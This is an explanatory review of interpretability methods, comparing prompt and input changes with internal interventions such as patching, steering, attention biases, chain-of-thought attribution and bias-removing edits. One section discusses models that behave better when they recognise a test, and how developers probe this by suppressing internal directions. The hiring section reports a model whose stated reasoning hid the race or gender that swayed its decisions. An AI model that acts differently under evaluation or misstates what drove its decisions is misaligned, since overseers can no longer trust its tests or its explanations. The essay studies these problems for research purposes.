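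Researchers can therefore check every learned patch by comparing its effect with that of patching the whole activation at the same place. By that standard, even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has a somewhat inflated effect, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the full patch. The direction may still represent the order of the names, but some of its effect probably comes from the way it was trained.

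Patching a whole activation can also create an unusual combination of activations, since those at other positions still come from the original input. In Pythia-410M, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the positions of two words in layer 14 and got 120.3% of the effect of switching the entire input. Patching every position in a layer is the only certain way to avoid such combinations, since it amounts to changing the input.

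### Can a prompt reproduce a steered state?

Steering a model means adding a vector to its residual stream, usually at every token position, to push its behaviour one way. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, asked whether any prompt could put the model in the same state. Prompts consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so it is possible to list them one by one. The activations they produce are therefore separate points in a continuous space, and a steered activation would have to land exactly on one of them. Mishra and colleagues prove that

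P(r̃ = r′) = 0,

where r̃ is the steered activation on one prompt and r′ is the unsteered activation on another.

The proof assumes that the network's activation functions are smooth, like GELU or tanh, and that its weights start from an ordinary random distribution and change through a finite number of training steps. The steering vector can be random, or it can be the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts, provided the prompts vary in length and wording. Someone could design a vector to match another prompt's activation at one token, but the two runs would then almost surely differ at the next token. The proof also assumes that activations are exact real numbers, so it does not cover quantisation, which rounds them to save memory.

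Exact matches are impossible for almost any continuous change, however small. The theorem would still hold if the steering vector were a billion times shorter and had no noticeable effect on the model's text. Similarly, a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 almost surely has infinitely many decimal places, but some number with three decimal places is always within 0.0005 of it. It would be more useful to know whether some prompt comes close enough to a steered state to produce the same behaviour, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work.

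Experiments by Mishra and colleagues give some indirect evidence. They steered three models with up to about a billion parameters, using ten prompts for each of two kinds of steering. They then tried to recover the prompts with SipIt, an algorithm that tries every token in the vocabulary at each position until one reproduces the given activation. SipIt recovered the original prompts from natural activations but failed at the first token for every steered run. When they chose the nearest token at each position instead, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as if there had been no steering.

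This search covers only prompts of the same length as the original. At the first position, the activation also depends on a single token, so there are only as many natural states to compare as there are tokens in the vocabulary. A longer prompt might come much closer at later positions.

Mishra and colleagues also put up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour before the prompt. With 32 or more examples, Llama-3.2-1B increasingly behaved as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. Adding any text of that length may have caused some of this distance, and a comparison with unrelated text of the same length could show how much. Automatic prompt optimisation didn't reproduce the steered states either.

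These results suggest that prompting and steering can produce similar behaviour through different internal states. They don't support the paper's broader claim that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt". In one experiment, Llama-3.2-1B copied a steered reply word for word from its prompt, but its activations differed from those under steering.

### Where do soft changes to attention stand?

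Adjusting attention differs from steering because it adds no outside vector. When a bias is added to the attention logits, the head still outputs a weighted average of its existing value vectors. Suppose the image tokens have a value of 4, the text tokens have a value of 5, and the image tokens receive 0.20 of the head's attention. The output is 4.8. Adding a bias of 1 to the image logits changes it to about 4.6, and no bias can move it outside the range from 4 to 5. Multiplying the image weight by 1.4 and the text weight by 0.5 without renormalising gives 0.28 × 4 + 0.40 × 5 = 3.12, which no set of normalised attention weights could produce from those values.

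Staying inside this range doesn't guarantee an ordinary state, as the midpoint between the two A states showed. Even if each head's attention is within its usual range, many heads may change together in a way they never do naturally. When Gandikota and Bau applied their bias to every head, the model's output broke down. A strong bias that takes attention from the sink, as in Das's experiment, may also make a head's output unusually large.

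Small changes to attention may keep a model close to its natural states, but researchers have to measure this, perhaps with the distances that Grant and colleagues used. If a bias raises a head's attention to the picture from 0.20 to 0.40, a researcher could collect ordinary captions in which the same head gives the picture about 0.40 without intervention. The researcher would then compare the residual streams of the adjusted and ordinary runs, using the distance between two groups of ordinary runs as a baseline. The comparison should include later layers, where the effects of many adjusted heads accumulate. Repeating it with larger biases would show roughly when the model leaves its usual range, and whether the captions improve before or after that point.

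## What happens when both approaches are tried on the same cases?

Several researchers have applied input changes and internal interventions to the same cases and scored both. Internal interventions often score better, but the tests rarely compare equally strong versions of the two approaches.

### Choosing the wrong tool

Language models can call tools, which are outside programs such as a weather service. The prompt lists each tool's name and description, and the model has to write the name of the one it needs. In *Looking Is Not Picking*, Chen (2026) tested three open models on 300 tasks each from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark. Chen treated the most probable tool name as the model's choice. The models chose wrongly in 198 of the 900 cases.

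Chen then made changes that favoured the right tool and counted how many failures the changes fixed and how many of the 702 correct choices they broke.

| Change | Failures repaired | Correct choices broken | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78.0% |
| List the right tool first | 18.2% | 5.1% | 78.0% |
| List the right tool twice | 16.7% | 4.1% | 78.4% |
| Add a bias to attention to the right tool | 90.9% | 2.7% | 95.9% |
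| Add a steering vector for the right tool | 90.9% | 1.9% | 96.6% |
| Raise the output score of the right name | 59.1% | 0.0% | 91.0% |
| Add the attention bias to the description only | 43.9% | 38.7% | 57.4% |

Listing the right tool first fixed 36 failures but caused 36 new ones, so accuracy stayed the same. Chen concludes that the fault lies in how the late layers turn information into a choice, not in the prompt.

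The comparison is uneven, however, because the internal changes push the model towards the right tool much harder than the input changes do, although all of them require knowing which tool is right. Chen added an attention bias of 8 to every head in every layer, enough to raise a head's attention to the right tool from 2% to 98%. The comparison did not include a prompt of similar strength, which would name the tool to use. The 59.1% for raising the output score also depends on strength, because a large enough increase would repair every failure.

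The boosted text included the tool's name, so the bias may only have made the name easier to copy. To test this, Chen also boosted the description without the name. This repaired 43.9% of the failures, while choosing at random would repair about 21%, which suggests that attention to the description does influence the choice. But it also broke so many correct choices that accuracy fell by about 20 points. Including the name seems to be why the main result broke so few.

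Chen also argues that the attention bias and the steering vector repair largely the same failures. Of the failures that at least one method repaired, 86.5% were repaired by both. But if two unrelated methods each repaired a share p of the failures, the expected overlap would be about p / (2 − p), or 83% when p is 90.9%. The observed overlap is therefore weak evidence that the two methods correct the same fault.

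The attention weights before any intervention are better evidence. In 80% of the failures, the right tool received more attention than any other. Chen takes this to mean that the models attend to the right tool and still pick another. But the attention was averaged over all heads and layers, so the few heads that determine the choice could still be attending mostly to the wrong tool.

The scoring procedure also affects the result. When the models wrote their calls freely, they named the right tool 92.9% of the time with no intervention. That leaves about 64 failures, so at least 134 of the original 198 cases were correct when the model could write in its usual format. In free writing, a bias of 8 reduced the share of right names to 20%. A bias of 2 corrected 67% of the remaining naming failures and made 4% of the correct names wrong. But a call also needs the right details, such as the city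 for a weather forecast, and the share of calls with both right fell from 63% to 59%.

The internal tests showed how the bias's effect depended on which layers received it, which the prompt edits could not show. Chen applied the bias to one quarter of the layers at a time in two models, using a set of artificial tasks. Applying it to the deepest quarter raised accuracy from 81.7% to 99.2%, but applying it to either of the first two quarters made the models less likely to choose the right tool.

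Chen also built a method that works without knowing the right answer. When the model's two most probable tools are close in probability, the method takes the three most probable and picks the one that receives the most attention. This raised accuracy on the 900 tasks from 78.0% to 89.9%. Chen then put the method's recommendation into the prompt as a one-line hint and let the models write the whole call. Under the benchmark's full scoring, 59.0% of calls were correct with the hint and 57.2% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Forcing the models to begin with the recommended tool's name lowered the share of correct calls to 38.9%.

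### Deleting or masking a step of reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each step becomes part of the input for later steps, so a researcher can test a step's influence by changing its text or by blocking attention to it.

AttriCoT, the method of Wei and colleagues, deletes text. It splits the prompt and the reply into units, such as sentences or paragraphs, and removes one at a time. After each deletion the model processes the remaining text once, and AttriCoT records the average log-probability per token of every later unit. For each later unit it then fits a linear model,

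score = γ + β1·I1 + β2·I2 + …,

where I1 is 1 if the first unit is present and 0 if it is missing, and β1 is that unit's importance.

If a step has an average log-probability of −0.2 when the text is complete, −0.9 without the first unit and −0.3 without the second, the units' importance scores are 0.7 and 0.1. With one unit missing from each run, the regression has as many unknowns as distinct measurements, so it reproduces these drops. In this form, AttriCoT is the basic deletion test applied to every step at once, and it also misses duplicated information. A larger version also deletes random pairs of units, which gives the regression more distinct measurements.

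To compare methods, Wei and colleagues delete the units that each method ranks highest, up to 20% of the units before a given step, and measure how far the step's log-probability falls. The area under this curve is the method's score. These are the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for DS-Llama-8B, a reasoning model:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 |
| AttriCoT with pairs | 232 |
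| Thought Anchors, as rebuilt for the comparison | 196 |
| Asking a larger language model to rank the units | 136 |
| Setting attention to zero in one layer | 107 |

Deleting text appears to work more than twice as well as intervening on attention, but the test favours deletion because its score measures what happens after text is deleted. AttriCoT even uses the same measure as the test, the log-probability of the original words.

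The attention method is also only an approximation. It removes attention to a unit in one layer, recalculates that layer's output, and feeds the result straight to the final matrix, skipping all later layers. It also leaves in place any information that other steps took in from the unit in earlier layers. Wei and colleagues tried five layers in each model and reported the best result. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the scores ranged from 49 to 87 depending on the layer. The score of 107 is therefore weak evidence of how well a full attention intervention would do.

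The score of 196 does not fill this gap. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured a sentence's influence by blocking attention to it, but the version that Wei and colleagues rebuilt deletes the text. This version differs from AttriCoT mainly in measuring how the probabilities of all possible next tokens change, instead of only the probability of the original words. Comparing 231 with 196 therefore compares two ways of scoring a deletion.

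Even the original masking method is close to deletion. Bogdan and colleagues stop every later token from attending to a sentence in any layer or head. Earlier tokens could never attend to it, so the sentence can no longer affect the rest of the run. The main difference from deletion is that later tokens keep their original positions, which leaves a gap in the numbering.

Bogdan and colleagues warn that masking makes the model process information unlike what it normally processes. Deletion has the same problem, because later text may refer to something in the missing sentence. Their other method avoids this by letting the model write a replacement. They generate 100 new continuations from the start of a sentence, keep those in which the new sentence has a different meaning, and compare them with continuations that keep the original sentence.

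One study applied both methods to 20 chains of thought that a 14-billion-parameter model produced on ten hard mathematics problems. For each pair of sentences, it measured how much the earlier one affected the later one. The rank correlation between the two methods averaged 0.20 and was positive in 19 of the 20 chains. For sentences fewer than five apart, the average rose to 0.34.

Bogdan and colleagues call this agreement substantial, given that the methods measure different effects and resampling is noisy. Masking keeps the later text fixed, so it measures whether a sentence still matters once the later steps are written out. Resampling lets the later text change, so it also includes effects that pass through new steps. This could explain much of the disagreement, but a correlation of 0.20 is too low for one method to replace the other.

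One example shows how resampling and masking can complement each other. The model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits with four bits each make 20, but the answer is 19 because the leading zero doesn't count. Resampling showed that the chance of a correct answer rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposed converting the number to decimal. Masking linked sentence 12, where the model decided to check its answer of 20, to the later sentences that reported 19 and explained the difference.

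### Distorting the picture or changing attention

For object hallucination, the closest comparison is between visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which Leng and colleagues introduced, and CausalMM. VCD runs the model a second time on a distorted copy of the picture and favours words that depend on the clear version. CausalMM does much the same with scrambled attention. Yu and colleagues compared both with Owl and with Liu and colleagues' method, which raises attention to the picture and also subtracts the output of a run without it. These are their results for LLaVA-1.5 on 500 photographs:

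| Method | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of all objects mentioned | Average caption length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 16.4% | 108.7 |
| VCD | 44.6% | 14.4% | 93.8 |
| CausalMM | 35.8% | 12.3% | 87.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | 31.8% | 10.3% | 85.2 |
| Owl | 26.2% | 8.1% | 98.4 |

The methods that change attention had clearly fewer errors than the one that distorts the picture. But CausalMM and Liu and colleagues' method also produced the shortest captions, and the results for MiniGPT-4, another model in the comparison, suggest that caption length affects the number of errors. Liu and colleagues' method cut MiniGPT-4's share of captions with an invented object from 34.2% to 24.8%, but the share of mentioned objects that were invented rose from 8.8% to 9.3%. The captions were 17% shorter, so the model probably made fewer errors because it mentioned fewer objects.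 Owl lowered both error rates on all three models and shortened the captions by less than 10%.

POPE asks yes-or-no questions, so answer length can't affect its scores. Its hardest setting asks about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. There, LLaVA-1.5 scored 80.2 with no method, 82.9 with CausalMM, 87.5 with VCD, 90.3 with Liu and colleagues' method and 90.5 with Owl. Distorting the picture (VCD) worked better than scrambling attention (CausalMM) on this model, but the order reversed on the other two models. The advantage of attention methods therefore depends on the task and the model.

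Yu and colleagues report the best of 20 runs for each method, which favours methods whose results vary from run to run. If a method averages 32% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, its best of 20 runs will typically be about 29%, whereas a method that always writes the same captions gets no benefit. Reporting the best run is unlikely to explain the whole 18-point gap between VCD and Owl, but it could explain part of the gap between Owl and Liu and colleagues' method.

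Yu and colleagues also adjusted Owl's settings for each model. All three models date from 2023, and newer models hallucinate fewer objects, so the improvements may be smaller on them.

### Reducing bias in hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, compared written instructions with an internal edit. They asked language models whether to interview the person described in a real résumé and changed the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

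With a simple prompt, the interview rates for Black and White applicants differed by at most about 2 percentage points in four open models. Adding a description of Meta from its careers page raised the gap in one of them, Mistral Small 24B, from 2 points to 11. Across all the models and company descriptions, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female applicants. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description did not eliminate the gaps.

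To edit the models internally, Karvonen and Marks looked for directions in the activations that differ between Black and White applicants, or between women and men, in a separate set of invented scenarios. They then changed each activation h to

h − (h·u − b)·u,

where u is the direction, h·u is the activation's position along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If one group averages 3 and the other 1, the edit puts every applicant at 2. This is a hard intervention on one direction, because the new position no longer depends on the résumé. Information about race or gender can still reach the output along other directions, but in practice the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1.

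The edit also worked on anonymous résumés. Karvonen and Marks added to each résumé membership of an alumni network for either a historically Black college or a mostly White one. The models favoured applicants from the Black colleges, and the edit removed most of the difference. Hiding names alone would not have removed it.

The edited models also received the anti-discrimination instructions, so the comparison shows that adding the edit achieved something the instructions alone did not. It does not show how well the edit would work without them.

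The edit had side effects. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B accepted 53.5% of applicants before the edit and 67.0% afterwards. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but the edit probably made this model more lenient in general. If race and gender each created a gap of 12 points, and the edit closed both by raising everyone to the rate of the most favoured group, the average would rise by only 12 points, but it rose by 13.5.

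Karvonen and Marks still needed input perturbation, because they measured the gaps by changing names and pronouns. Reading the models' written reasoning would not have been enough. Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, changed its decision on 63 résumés depending on the applicant's apparent race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either. Karvonen and Marks also tried to predict from internal measurements which models would become biased in realistic settings. They saw some signs of a relationship, but they had few models, and their attempts to predict which instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

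Newer studies also find that prompting is unreliable. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) reviews conflicting results. Fairness instructions reduced bias against disabled people in one study but only hid it in another. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) reports that asking models to explain their decisions slightly increased the average disparity between groups, from 0.065 to 0.072 when the models compared candidates directly. The effect differed between models.

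The size of the bias also depends on the test. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 models by changing details in applications. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White applicants by 2.12 points. Models from 2024 onwards either showed no racial gap or favoured Black applicants by 0.37 to 3.01 points. These gaps are much smaller than the 12 points Karvonen and Marks found with added company details, so an edit that removes a large gap in one setting may have little to correct in another.

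### When a model recognises a test

Developers face a similar choice in safety testing. A model may behave better when a prompt looks like a test than in ordinary use, and Karvonen and Marks note that it is then hard to tell from behaviour alone whether the model is really fair or only complying for the test. Developers can make the prompt more realistic, or keep the prompt and suppress the internal directions that are active when a model treats a situation as a test. Anthropic has described both approaches in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

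Realistic prompts are closer to how people use the model, but adding realistic details changes many things at once. If the model then behaves worse, any of those details could be the cause. In the hiring experiments, adding company details substantially changed the models' decisions, and nothing in the results suggests that this was because the prompts looked less like tests.

Suppressing a direction linked to recognising a test leaves the prompt unchanged, so any change in behaviour must come from the intervention. But the direction may also represent something else, such as general caution, and a less cautious model would behave worse whether or not it had recognised the test. The intervention may also create an internal state that no prompt produces. Suppressing random directions by the same amount would help show whether any disturbance of that size has a similar effect. Worse behaviour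 under both realistic prompts and suppression would be stronger evidence that recognising the test affects behaviour than either result alone.

### Cost and access

The number of runs can differ more within each approach than between the two. The chains of thought that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences, and the table shows how much work it takes to test every sentence in a chain of that length.

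| Method | Work | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Delete each sentence | 145 passes over existing text | Probabilities of the original words |
| Block attention to each sentence | 145 passes over existing text | Model weights |
| Set attention to zero in one layer | 1 full pass and 144 short calculations | Model weights |
| Resample each sentence | About 14,400 new continuations | Ability to continue a partial chain of thought |

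Resampling takes by far the most compute. The chains averaged 4,208 tokens, so if new continuations average half that length, testing one chain means generating about 30 million tokens.

Patching components one at a time can also be slow. Testing every attention head in LLaVA-1.5-7B in one direction takes 1,024 patched runs for each pair of inputs. Interventions that researchers choose in advance need much less computation. Owl and VCD each compute two sets of scores for every word, which roughly doubles the computation needed to write a caption. The hiring edit uses two groups of prompts to find a direction, then adds only a small calculation at each layer. Chen's method of picking a tool by attention takes about 1.2 times as long as an ordinary reply.

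The main obstacle to using Chen's method is getting the attention weights, rather than speed. vLLM, a program that many organisations use to run language models, does not expose them. Fast attention software avoids storing the full table of weights because it can be enormous. For a text of 4,208 tokens, each head has a table of about 17.7 million entries. The model that Bogdan and colleagues used has 1,920 heads, so storing all the tables would take about 34 billion entries, or 68 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. Chen had to switch to slower software that keeps the weights, which is practical for tool prompts of a few hundred tokens but much harder for long documents.

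Software can also ignore an intervention without producing an error. When Chen added an attention bias to Phi-3.5-mini, the probability of the right tool stayed at 0.164 regardless of the bias's strength or target. Chen traced this to the model's attention code, which does not use the bias it receives. A researcher who had tried only one strength might have concluded that attention does not affect this model's choices.

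Outsiders can't make these interventions on closed commercial models. Karvonen and Marks tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash with different prompts, but could edit only the open models. Even some input methods need more than the text of a reply. AttriCoT requires the probabilities of words the model has already written. Resampling requires a service that accepts a partial chain of thought, and commercial providers often hide the chain of thought.

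Studying an open model in place of a closed one is risky, because the racial gaps in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* varied with a model's age, provider and size, and sometimes changed direction. An auditor who finds and removes a bias inside one model still has to change the names on applications to find out whether another model has it.
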